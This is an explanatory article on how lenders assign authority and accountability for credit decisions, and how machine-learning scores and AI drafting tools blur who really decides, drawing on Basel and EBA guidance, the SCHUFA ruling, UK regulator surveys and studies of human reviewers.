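# Responsibility for credit decisions when AI models shape them

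## How lenders divide responsibility for a credit decision

In a credit decision, a lender chooses whether to lend to an applicant, how much, and on what terms. In a very small firm, one manager may read the application, decide and sign. In a bank, the work passes through several departments, each responsible for its own part. Business staff find the borrower, analysts or a scoring formula estimate the risk, and someone with the authority approves or refuses the loan. Other teams check that the loan is lawful, that the data is protected from outsiders, and that colleagues followed the policy.

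Banks built this division of labour around decisions that a person made, or that came from a formula a person could read. Many lenders now estimate risk with a machine-learning model, a program that finds its own patterns in the records of past loans, and some give their staff summaries drafted by a generative AI model. The same departments still sign off on decisions, but it is less clear that the people who sign still control the outcome. The older arrangement is easiest to understand by following two loans, one to a consumer and one to a company, through a lender that uses no machine learning.

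The international reference for such a lender is the *Principles for the Management of Credit Risk* (2025) from the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors agree common standards. The committee first published the principles in 2000, revised them on 30 April 2025, and included them in a draft edition of all its guidance, *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), in February 2026. It writes mainly for large international banks and lets smaller ones apply the text in proportion to their size. In the European Union, the *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) are in force. They come from the European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for the bloc's bank supervisors. According to Financial Institutions News' *EBA publishes loan origination guidelines* (2020), they cover loans to consumers, small firms and large companies, as well as the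 use of automated models in credit decisions.

### A consumer loan

Take an invented applicant for a personal loan. If he repays, the lender earns 1,200; if he defaults, it loses 6,000.

The borrower applies on the lender's website. His application goes to origination, the business staff and systems that find borrowers, take applications and propose or grant loans. Origination collects details of his income, job, housing and debts, checks his identity and buys a report from a credit bureau, a company that keeps people's repayment histories. These records start the credit file. *General credit risk management* (2026), the chapter of the Basel Committee's draft edition that contains the credit principles, calls for a file that shows the borrower's current finances and lets a reader trace the decisions staff made about the loan.

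Next comes the scorecard. This is a table that gives points for each fact about the applicant, and the total stands for a chance of default. The applicant gets 22 points as a tenant, 35 for three years in his job, 30 for the share of his card limits he uses, 30 for his income set against his debts, and 27 for a credit history with one missed payment: 144 in all. Suppose that 100 points mean even odds and that every further 20 points double the odds of repayment. Then

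PD = 1 / (1 + 2^((points − 100) / 20))

where PD is the probability of default, the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a stated period. At 144 points the lender expects about 4.6 repayments for every default, which is a PD of 18%. With a clean history the applicant would have earned 47 points on that line instead of 27, and his PD would be just under 10%. Analysts set the points by fitting them to past loans whose outcome they know, usually with a method called logistic regression, but once the table exists a clerk could apply it with a pencil.

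The lending system then applies policy rules, which hold whatever the score. For example, the applicant must be an adult, have no overdue debt with the lender, and commit no more than a set share of income to repayments. The system also compares the score with the cut-off, the score at which the lender's policy switches from approval to refusal. For most applicants, these checks settle the decision, and no employee looks at the case. The people who decided it are in effect those who chose the points, the rules and the cut-off, possibly months before the application.

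A PD of 18% is close to this lender's cut-off, so the system refers the application to an underwriter in the credit risk team, who reads the bank statements and may ask for a payslip. The underwriter can decide because the lender has delegated its authority to lend. The board approves the general criteria, senior management divides up the power to approve loans, and each person given that power has a written limit, perhaps 15,000 for an underwriter and 50,000 for the head of the team. The Basel Committee wants these limits to match each person's expertise, and banks to specify who has final authority over a loan and any change in its terms. If the underwriter departs from what the score and policy indicate, the decision is called an override, and the file should show who made it and why.

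Once a loan is approved, a back-office team called credit administration checks the signed agreement, records the loan in the lender's accounts and releases the money. The Basel Committee wants the people who wire funds or enter limits in the database to report to managers outside both origination and approval, which makes it harder for one person to approve a loan and pay it out alone. The lender then monitors the borrower's payments and the performance of its loans as a group. If applicants with 144 points turn out to default at 25%, for example, the scorecard needs revising.

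### A corporate loan

A machine-tool maker asks the same lender for 8 million to build a second plant. The lender has no points table for such a loan. A relationship manager in origination, who may have known the owners for years, gathers accounts and forecasts, and a credit analyst writes a proposal. The Basel Committee lists what the analyst should consider, including the purpose of the loan, the source of repayment, the firm's repayment history, its future cash flow under various scenarios, the owners' business expertise and the state of the industry. The proposal also covers collateral and covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a set multiple of earnings. The committee wants the loan to be based primarily on the borrower's capacity to repay, so a mortgage on the new plant cannot make up for inadequate analysis.

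The analyst condenses all this into a rating, a grade on the bank's internal scale that serves roughly the same purpose as the score in consumer lending. The rating involves far more judgement, and the analyst may work closely with colleagues who want the deal, so the committee wants a credit review function independent of the originators to set or confirm it. The rating often also affects how much the bank may lend to the firm in total. When calculating that total, the bank must count companies under common control as a single borrower.

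Eight million is above anyone's personal limit at this lender, so the proposal goes to the credit committee, a group of senior people who approve large loans together. They can approve, refuse, or approve on conditions. According to *EBA Sustainable Lending Guidelines*, an entry in the online handbook Open Risk Manual, the EBA's guidelines require the decision to be clear and well documented and to include every condition for signing and paying out. The Basel text also calls for a clear audit trail naming the individuals or committees who gave input and those who decided. For a loan like this one, an outsider could tell from the minutes who approved it and what they had read.

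Individual staff are also more involved in monitoring a firm's loan than a consumer's. The business unit keeps the file current and obtains the firm's new accounts each year, and named individuals follow the credit quality and the collateral. Open Risk Manual's *EBA Guidelines on Loan Origination and Monitoring* shows that the EBA's text has separate parts on covenants, early warning indicators and how staff escalate a warning. If the firm gets into serious trouble, the Basel Committee thinks it important to move the loan from the people who made it to a separate workout team.

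### What each function may decide, stop and record

Six functions have worked on these two loans or will do so later. The Basel text lets banks arrange these functions differently, so this section describes a common pattern and marks the published rules where they exist.

Origination decides whom to approach, what to offer and whether to put a case forward. It may also grant standard consumer loans within policy. It can drop a case but cannot force one through. It must record the application data and supporting evidence, and keep the file up to date after the loan is paid out. Its head reports to the chief executive.

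The credit risk team writes the lending criteria, builds or buys the scorecard, has it tested under separate model validation rules, confirms ratings and decides referred cases. At many lenders it can refuse a loan that the origination team wants to make. It must record the rating or score, the grounds, the name of whoever decided and any exception to policy. It reports to the chief risk officer. In the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), that officer reports directly to the board or its risk committee and has no financial responsibility for any business that earns revenue.

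A chief risk officer who sits on the credit committee and approves the machine-tool loan may later have to criticise it. The Basel Committee notes that some banks have found it better to give the officer a veto but no power to approve.

Compliance turns the law into internal rules, advises staff and monitors whether they comply. It seldom decides individual loans. The Basel Committee says compliance should have authority, resources and access to the board but does not mention a veto over lending, though many lenders let compliance block a new product or a standard letter. Compliance keeps policies, test results and records of breaches. It reports to senior management and, when appropriate, directly to the board.

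The information security team decides who may open the credit file, who may change the scoring system and which outside connections are acceptable. It can refuse access or delay a software release, which gives it considerable power over lending at an automated lender, although these actions are not usually considered credit decisions. It keeps the access logs, change records and incident reports. The team commonly reports to the head of technology or the head of risk.

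Internal auditors choose what to inspect and reach their own conclusions, but they cannot veto anything. They must not have helped to build or run what they examine. For lending, the Basel Committee wants audits to confirm that loans comply with policy, that the right people authorised them and that senior management gets accurate reports of their existence, quality and value. The auditors report their findings in writing to the board's audit committee.

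Senior management carries out the credit strategy that the board approves, and it assigns the powers of everyone described above. It can tighten the criteria or close a product, and its members often sit on the credit committee. It must maintain the written policies and delegations, and it reports to the board. The board reviews the strategy at least once a year. However, the Basel Committee considers it important that board members do not override the credit-granting process, so a director should not be able to get a friend's loan approved.

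### The three lines model

Supervisors group most of these functions into the three lines model, also called the three lines of defence. In the Basel Committee's version, the first line is the business line, which takes risk and is accountable for managing it. Risk management and compliance, both independent of the business, form the second line and oversee the first. Internal audit, the third line, is independent of the other two and gives the board assurance that the arrangement works.

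The main reason for the separation is pay. Suppose a salesperson earns a commission of 40 on each loan. On the consumer loan with a PD of 18%, the lender can expect 0.82 × 1,200 − 0.18 × 6,000 = −96, an average loss of 96. The salesperson gains 40 whether or not the borrower repays, and may have changed jobs by the time the borrower defaults. Even an honest salesperson paid this way will tend to read a doubtful payslip generously. The Basel Committee warns of this conflict for staff whose managers judge and reward them on loan volume or short-term profit. In its governance chapter, it says the pay of control staff should depend mainly on their own objectives and not on the business they oversee. According to the text reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Objectivity and impartiality in credit decision-making*, the EBA also requires controls that ensure objectivity and impartiality in credit decisions,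 and oversight of the people who make them.

When a bank separates underwriting from managing the client relationship, the person judging the loan has less to gain from approving it but also knows less about the borrower. The relationship manager has visited the borrower's plant, while the underwriter has only the file, which the relationship manager largely wrote.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. Its standards for large ones define the lines by what a unit does and whom it reports to, whatever the unit is called, and recognise three kinds of unit. A front line unit is accountable for one of the listed risks, which include credit, operational and compliance risk. It also earns revenue or cuts costs, supports the delivery of products to customers, or supplies technology to units covered by the standards. Units that provide legal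 services are ordinarily not front line units. Independent risk management is any unit responsible for identifying, measuring, monitoring or controlling the bank's aggregate risks. Internal audit checks the work of the other two.

These standards define independence by reporting lines. No front line executive may oversee risk management or audit. The board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive, and the audit committee does the same for the chief auditor. The OCC also requires risk management to tell the chief executive and the board when its view of a material risk differs from the front line's, and to tell the board when its view differs from the chief executive's.

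Under the technology clause of the US definition, an information security team that runs access controls for the lending system looks like a front line unit, although its members may think of themselves as a control function. The Basel Committee's guidance on operational risk applies the three lines to information technology too, so a bank needs someone independent to oversee the people who run its security defences. Underwriters are harder to classify because they belong to credit risk, which is supposed to oversee risk-taking, yet they take part in it by approving loans. The Basel text allows the structure to vary and requires only that each line's duties are well defined.

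The OCC's standards apply to banks with average assets of at least $50 billion. On 23 December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion. According to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*, this would cut the number of organisations under the standards from 31 to five. The OCC also asked whether to loosen the definitions of the three units. The threshold in the code was still $50 billion on 24 August 2026. FMSB's *3 Lines Model* (2023) acknowledges that critics have at times called the three lines model badly designed, badly implemented or both.

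### Four meanings of "responsible"

When a bank calls someone responsible for a loan, it can mean any of four things. The person may perform a task, such as typing in the income. They may have authority to decide, so that their yes or no binds the lender. They may have to answer for the result by explaining a bad outcome to a superior and taking the consequences at work. Or they may be legally liable, so that a court or regulator can order them to pay or to change their practices. For most purposes the company is the liable party, though some countries also hold named managers personally liable.

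In a one-person lender all four meanings fall on the same head. In a bank they come apart, and delegation is what separates them. The Basel Committee lets a board delegate some of its functions to its committees "though not its responsibilities", and it keeps a bank responsible for assessing its own risks even when the bank buys the risk model from outside. For the consumer loan, a typical lender would divide things like this:

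| Step | Performs the task | Has authority to decide | Answers for the result | Legally liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the application | Origination staff and website | Head of origination, within policy | Head of origination | Lender; the applicant for false statements |
| Setting scorecard, rules and cut-off | Credit risk analysts | Senior management, under criteria the board approves | Chief risk officer | Lender |
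| Deciding a clear case | Lending system | Senior management, in advance, through the rules and cut-off | Head of consumer lending | Lender |
| Deciding a referred case | Underwriter | Underwriter, up to a personal limit | Underwriter for the judgement, head of consumer lending for the loss | Lender |
| Telling the applicant | Origination, in wording that compliance has checked | Head of consumer lending | Head of consumer lending | Lender |
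| Protecting the file | Security and technology staff | Head of information security | Head of information security | Lender |
| Paying out and monitoring | Credit administration, then the business unit | Their managers, within the approved terms | Head of consumer lending | Lender; the borrower for repayment |
| Checking the process afterwards | Internal auditors | Head of internal audit, on what to inspect | Head of internal audit, for the quality of the audit | Lender |

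The row for the clear case differs from the others. A machine performs the task, the people with authority exercised that authority earlier and never saw the applicant, and the manager who answers for the loss may have had little say over the cut-off. This is tolerable with a scorecard because the manager can see from the sheet of points how the lender reached 144 and dispute any line with the credit risk team.

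### What a machine-learning model changes in the score

A machine-learning model replaces the scorecard. One common kind consists of several hundred small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has missed more than one payment or has a card balance above half the limit. The computer builds the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their answers to get a probability of default (PD). The lender can feed in hundreds of facts, while a scorecard might use a dozen.

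Both methods learn from past loans, so they differ partly in degree. Analysts can build a complicated scorecard or restrict a machine-learning model to a simple form. But the scorecard takes 20 points off every applicant's score for a missed payment, while in the trees the effect varies. A missed payment may count heavily against an applicant who has just changed jobs and hardly at all against one with ten years in the same post, because that combination came from the data and nobody chose it. Lenders accept this because they hope to rank applicants more accurately. An underwriter who used to see that one missed payment had moved the PD from 10% to 18% now receives the 18%, perhaps with a second program's estimate of the main factors.

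## How a model's score becomes the lending decision

The underwriter receives the 18% after other people have made all the choices that went into it, most of them well before the applicant opened the lender's website.

### From data to action

When the applicant submits his form, the lender's software combines his answers with the credit bureau's report and converts them into the inputs the model needs, such as the number of months since his last missed payment. Each tree in the model then adds a small positive or negative number, depending on which of its branches he falls into. The software sums these numbers to a total, s, and turns the total into a probability:

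PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For this applicant, s is −1.52, which gives a PD of 18% as his score. The lender can't decide whether to lend from this score alone.

For that, the lender needs to know how much money is at stake. If p is the PD, a loan earns the gain with probability 1 − p and costs the loss with probability p:

Expected result = (1 − p) × gain − p × loss

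The lender breaks even when the two terms are equal, and solving for p gives

Break-even PD = gain / (gain + loss)

With a gain of 1,200 and a loss of 6,000, the break-even probability of default is 1,200 / 7,200, or 16.7%. One default cancels the profit on five repaid loans, so the lender needs more than five repaid loans for each default to make money. Applicants with an 18% probability of default repay about 4.6 loans for each default, so the expected result on this loan is −96.

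A lender that fully trusted its figures could approve everyone below the break-even PD of 16.7% and refuse everyone above it. This lender approves applicants below 12%, where it expects to make at least 336 per loan, and refuses those above 20%, where it expects to lose at least 240. It refers everyone in between to an underwriter, because an underwriter's time costs money and is worth most where the figures leave the decision most in doubt. If a review could reveal for certain whether a borrower would repay, it would save an average of 300 (5% of 6,000) on an applicant with a PD of 5%, whom the lender would otherwise approve. For an applicant exactly at break-even, it would be worth an average of 1,000, because the lender could lend only if the applicant would repay. Real reviews reveal much less, so they can change the decision only for applicants fairly near break-even.

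In the last step, the software compares the score of 18% with the cutoffs of 12% and 20%. Because the score falls between them, the software puts the case in the underwriter's queue. It would have issued a loan agreement at 11% and a refusal at 21%.

### What the lender settled before he applied

Analysts had to specify the target, which is the outcome the model predicts. "Default" could mean being 90 days late within one year, or at any point in the loan's three years. Many borrowers get into trouble only in the second or third year, so the same applicant might have a probability of default of 11% under the first definition and 18% under the second.

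The analysts also chose the past loans used to train the model. A lender knows how a loan turned out only if it granted the loan, so the records contain few people of the kind it used to refuse, and the estimates for such people are partly guesswork. If the loans come from a period of low unemployment, the model will tend to give PDs that are too low for a recession.

The gain and loss depend on assumptions about funding costs, early repayment and how much the lender recovers after a default. Finally, somebody set the thresholds at 12% and 20%. Who does each job varies between lenders, but the common pattern looks like this, with invented alternatives for the same applicant:

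| Choice | Who usually makes it | An alternative | Effect on the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: default within three years | Credit risk analysts | Default within one year, giving a PD of 11% | Software approves him |
| Training data: ten years of loans | Credit risk analysts or an outside supplier | Two unusually good years, giving a PD of 14% | Still referred, with an expected profit of 192 |
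| Gain of 1,200 and loss of 6,000 | Finance staff and product managers | A loss of 4,800, because the lender expects to recover more | Still referred, with an expected profit of 120 |
| Thresholds of 12% and 20% | Senior management, on a proposal from credit risk | A single cut-off at 16.7% | Software refuses him |

The choices also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose the analysts supply a one-year PD of 11% while the finance team supplies the profit and loss over three years. Both figures may be right, but the policy would automatically approve this applicant and lose an average of 96 on loans like his.

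The people in the table decided about a class of applicants, and this one turned out to belong to it.

### Formal and real authority

The underwriter's position is familiar in economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among several projects whose results neither knows at first. Some are disastrous, so neither wants to choose blindly. The boss learns the results with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

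A boss who knows the results picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate knows them, she does best to accept his recommendation, as long as their interests are close enough. He therefore decides in practice with probability

(1 − E) × e

although she never gives up the right to overrule him. A boss with too many projects to study has a low E, and real authority passes to whoever did study them.

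At the lender, the underwriter has the boss's formal authority, up to her personal limit of 15,000, and the score replaces the recommendation. The score arrives with every case, so e is close to 1. If she finds decisive information of her own in one of every five referred cases, the score in effect decides the other four.

The underwriter would have to learn little about this applicant to change the decision. At a PD of 18%, his odds of default are 0.18 / 0.82, or 0.22 to 1, and the break-even odds are 0.20 to 1. Evidence that is about 10% more common among people who repay than among people who default would bring him to break-even. For an applicant with a PD of 30%, the evidence would have to be more than twice as common among people who repay. A referral band close to break-even therefore gives the underwriter a real chance to change the outcome.

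The catch is that her evidence has to be new. If the model has already counted the applicant's income, a payslip confirming it should leave the PD at 18%. With the scorecard she could check the income line and see. With several hundred trees she may not know what the score already includes, and she could easily count the same fact twice or ignore one that the model never had. Her real authority depends on knowing this as much as on the size of her limit. (Whether reviewers do improve on scores in practice is a question for experiments.)

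Aghion and Tirole also found that a subordinate investigates less when the boss is more likely to overrule him. If the underwriter's bosses reverse most of her overrides, she has little reason to spend an hour phoning an employer.

Unlike a subordinate, a model has no interests and does not choose how hard to work. If the underwriter follows the score, the control she gives up goes to the people who chose the target, the data, the money figures and the thresholds. Some of it may go to nobody, because no one chose the combinations of facts that the trees derived from past loans.

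### An accurate score and permission to use it

Suppose the lender's records show that of every 100 applicants scored at 18%, 18 default, so the score is accurate, at least on average. If the lender refuses all 100, it avoids 18 bad loans and turns away 82 people who would have repaid. Better testing can confirm those numbers, but it can't establish that the lender should refuse all 100.

Deciding whether to use a score for lending takes different evidence from judging its accuracy. The break-even formula includes only the lender's money, so if a refused applicant pays 900 more to borrow elsewhere, the formula leaves that out. The lender must also check whether the law permits the inputs and whether the model was built for this purpose. A model that predicts who will miss a card payment, for example, may rank people badly for a three-year loan. The same accurate score may be acceptable for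 deciding who gets a payment reminder, where a mistake means an unnecessary text message, but unacceptable as the sole ground for refusing a loan. Technical staff can judge the score's accuracy, but someone with authority over lending has to authorise its use.

In practice the two easily merge, because a committee sees that a new model predicts better and approves it for that reason. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, published observations on firms' use of AI on 19 October 2026. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI. Some had started using tools before deciding who governed them, and staff had no clear way to challenge a decision when risks emerged. The FCA did not say how many firms it meant, and its observations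 cover finance in general.

Banks also seem willing to give up some understanding of their models for better performance. FT Longitude, a research company, surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries with the software firms SAS and Microsoft. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that 299 of the leaders said their banks use AI in credit and risk decisions, and that 63% would accept a model with little or no transparency if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity. Both software firms sell AI to banks, and what bankers say they would accept is weaker evidence than what they already use. Still, bankers seem unlikely to exaggerate this willingness in a survey about governance.

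The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that the traditional emphasis on how a model's inputs lead to its outputs was not tenable for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what the wider system may do. This is reasonable for judging accuracy, since a lender can count defaults without understanding how the model works. It is a weaker basis for authorising the model's use, because managers who don't know what drives a score can't easily tell what they are permitting. The underwriter also still can't tell whether the payslip adds information that the score doesn't already reflect.

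### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU Court of Justice considered who makes a lending decision when a person signs it but a score determines the outcome in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells lenders scores predicting how likely people are to meet their payments. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

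The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ challenged the refusal in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

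If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the article might not have protected anyone in OQ's position. The bureau would not have been covered because it made no decision, and the lender might not have been covered because an employee approved the refusal. The lender also could not have explained the score, since it generally did not know how the bureau had calculated it. To close this gap, the Court of Justice held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces such a probability, if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

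Whether a score falls under Article 22 depends on what lenders do with it. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases, and the Court of Justice relied on that finding. The score fell under Article 22 even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered real authority, which is effective control over a decision, rather than the formal right to make it.

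The court's holding concerns when a score counts as a decision. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) reads the case more broadly, citing it as linking human intervention to fairness. Article 22 still allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions resting on contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards.

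The judges did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it draws strongly on it. "Almost all cases" is enough, but it is unclear whether following the score in 70% of cases, or weighing it against two other scores, would be. The Wiesbaden court had told the judges it had serious doubts about a German law on scoring, and they left that court to decide whether the law provided a valid exception.

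The example lender built its own model, so it can't attribute the decision to a credit bureau. When its software refuses someone at 21%, Article 22 applies to the lender directly. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies to the applicant at 18%, who is referred to an underwriter. If underwriters refuse nearly everyone referred to them above 16.7%, his referral may be a formality. If they often approve such people after reading their bank statements, the lender has a good argument that a person decided. To make that argument, it needs to know how often its underwriters depart from the score. The ruling came after the UK had left the EU, so it does not bind UK courts.

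### The corporate file before the committee meets

The GDPR protects individuals, so the machine-tool maker from the earlier example can't rely on *SCHUFA*, although an owner who personally guarantees the company's loan might. In corporate lending, the committee still meets and its minutes still record who approved the loan, but AI has changed the work that comes before the meeting.

That work starts with spreading, which means copying figures from the borrower's accounts into the bank's standard template so that analysts can compare firms. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes AI tools that spread the accounts, rate the borrower and compare it with other firms before the relationship manager makes a call. In the article's hypothetical scenario, a bank buys a tool only for spreading. The tool begins to flag how close a borrower is to breaching a covenant,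 then to draft passages of the credit memo, the proposal that the committee reads. Portfolio managers come to rely on its alerts, and ratings start to change with its output. Nobody at the bank decided to use the tool in credit decisions, or updated the credit policy or the list of models. The scenario comes from a law firm and has no data behind it, so it illustrates how a tool's role could expand this way without showing how often that happens.

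The drift might affect whether the 8 million loan meets its covenant. The company reports earnings of 2 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, after paying 400,000 to move some machinery. The tool classes the move as a one-off cost and adds it back, which raises earnings to 2.4 million. The company already owes 1 million, so with the new loan its debt would be 9 million, or 3.75 times earnings. The proposed covenant allows up to 4 times. Without the added 400,000, debt would be 4.5 times earnings and the company would breach the covenant on the first day.

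The tool uses the 3.75 to suggest a rating, and a language model drafts a memo describing debt as comfortably within the limit. The analyst checks the memo against the spread, but the two necessarily agree because the memo is based on the spread. Credit review confirms the rating from the same spread. The committee now has three documents that seem to support each other, but all three depend on a judgement about moving costs that no person made and the memo does not mention.

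Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, uses the term "qualification attrition" for the loss of assumptions and doubts as an analysis passes from one contributor to the next. This loss leaves a "formation–authorisation gap" between the grounds an approver needs for a sound commitment and the grounds the approver can see and challenge, even when every contributor has worked competently. Hill's article is conceptual and concerns organisations in general. He has not tested the theory, so it can't establish that lenders have this problem.

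His most useful point for lenders is that the gap is different from a model's opacity. Anyone could follow the arithmetic of the add-back, and the committee still misses it. But a committee can sensibly approve a loan with help from a model it doesn't understand, if it has the test results and knows the model's limits. A longer memo doesn't help much, because 60 pages can bury an assumption that a one-page summary might omit. For this loan, the fix would be a line in the memo that gives both 3.75 and 4.5 and names the person who judged the cost to be a one-off.

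The Legal 500 article makes the related argument that AI can organise the information in a credit file and find inconsistencies, but can't supply evidence that someone who understood the borrower made the decision. People who open the file after a default will look for that evidence, and they won't find it in a memo that is complete and fluent but doesn't show which risks mattered.

### What the Bank of England and FCA found

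The best recent figures on AI use by UK financial firms come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026. It received responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, of which 105 answered the full set of questions. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), most of the detailed findings rest on those 105, and the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Large firms also weigh heavily in the count of AI systems, with the top ten respondents accounting for 43% of all those reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

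Of the 196 firms, 86% use AI, up from 75% in the 2024 edition, though the regulators warn that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed in between. On automated decisions, the published accounts give figures for AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks as well as advise. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the shares among firms that completed the full survey:

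| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people make | 80% |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting alone, but needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Starting and carrying out actions with limited human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. No more than 9% were using agents for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year.

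The example lender's software routinely approves and refuses applicants by comparing a score with two thresholds, yet the lender could properly report that it has no autonomous agents. The figures therefore don't show that people still decide nearly all loans. They also don't measure how closely people follow the advice they get, so "supporting decisions" could cover both an underwriter who investigates and one who signs off on every recommendation.

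The 2024 edition of the survey covered automated decisions more directly. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that, across the 118 firms surveyed, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. These are percentages of AI uses, while the 2026 figures are percentages of firms, so the 2% figures from the two years cannot be compared directly.

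Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI they developed themselves, compared with 24% for AI they bought from outside suppliers. Bought systems made up 39% of all reported systems, but 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material. For these highly material bought systems, 81% of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

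These are firms' descriptions of themselves, and they cover everything from coding assistants to insurance pricing, with no separate figure for credit. A firm can also have data scientists with a deep technical understanding of its models and underwriters with none. In 2024 the regulators asked a different question, and 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it. Because the wording changed, the two surveys can't show whether firms' understanding has improved.

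## What a human reviewer can change

A signature in the file doesn't show whether the underwriter investigated the case or just followed the score. To make the decision herself, a reviewer needs something the model lacks, usually a fact about the applicant, and enough time to find it. She also needs the skill to judge how far that fact should change the estimated probability of default, the authority to depart from the score, and managers who won't punish her for doing so. These conditions depend on one another, since experience and a high approval limit are of little use if she has no time to read the bank statements.

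### Eight minutes a case

Suppose the example lender receives 1,000 applications a day. Its software refers 200 of them to four reviewers, who each have seven hours for casework. Then

Time per case = 4 × 7 × 60 / 200 = 8.4 minutes

In that time a reviewer can compare the payslip with the form, skim the bank statements and write down a reason. She probably can't wait for an employer to call back. If she spends half an hour on ten of her 50 daily cases, she has three minutes for each of the other 40.

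*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese lender to small businesses whose loan officers typically meet each applicant online for about 30 minutes. At that pace, the four reviewers could handle 56 cases a day, and 200 cases would take 15 reviewers. The lender could instead narrow the range of scores it refers to reviewers, but then its software would decide the other 144 cases. Either way, managers determine in advance how much reviewing is possible.

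Longer reviews might well pay for themselves. Suppose a half-hour review costs the lender 30 and, in one case out of five, shows for certain whether the applicant will repay. For the applicant scored at 18%, whom the lender would otherwise refuse, the review is worth 0.2 × 0.82 × 1,200, or about 197.

### Facts that don't fit the form

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines what human reviewers add to decisions on German consumer loans of up to about one million euros. The team, led from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people. Ten interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors, financial supervisors and staff of SCHUFA, the credit bureau in the EU court case.

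The lenders' systems show staff a traffic light. Green means the front desk should generally approve the loan, and red means it should refuse. Yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

One adviser described a couple in which the husband had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension started. The money would easily cover the gap, but the system recorded him as having no income. At another lender, an employee processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. In both cases the reviewer knew something the system could not take into account. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and treat it as a separate reason for having people in the process.

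Experience can also mislead reviewers. An adviser recalled a customer he considered sound, whom colleagues turned down because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. If the bank's rating already reflects defaults by industry, these colleagues counted the same fact twice.

The interviews also suggest why reviewers might not use their authority. Staff who expect serious consequences for a wrong decision may stay with the system's recommendation, and a bonus for lending volume may push them towards approval. Reviewers also have little reason to look further if they believe the system has already considered everything, and many staff didn't understand the system. Some called it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules, and even experts who worked closely with lending sometimes overestimated what it could do.

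The lenders in this study were not using machine learning, and Züger and colleagues did not measure whether the loans turned out well. Many of the people who praised human judgement are also paid to exercise it. The study shows what kinds of facts a reviewer can contribute, but not how often those facts matter.

### Whether discretion improves lending

The best evidence that discretion can help comes from trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, a company that uses a neural network to score business customers and recommend how much credit each should get. From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers could raise or lower the recommended credit with a slider. Credit2B told them to use it to adjust for private information about a customer. The other suppliers saw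 only the recommendation.

With the slider, the gap between suppliers' actual lending and the recommendation grew 18% more than in the control group. Their total lending did not change, because they made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, their payment defaults fell 13% more than the control group's.

That gain came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private firms that used social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Discretion made payment performance worse where several suppliers competed for a customer. These suppliers may have accepted more risk to win business, since orders at suppliers with the slider grew 68% more than in the control group.

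The random assignment makes this strong evidence, but only for a narrow setting. The researchers counted any overdue bill as a default and had only two months of results. They also did not preregister their comparisons between types of customer, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. A supplier may have learned about its customer from years of orders, whereas an underwriter with 8.4 minutes and an unfamiliar applicant has much less to add.

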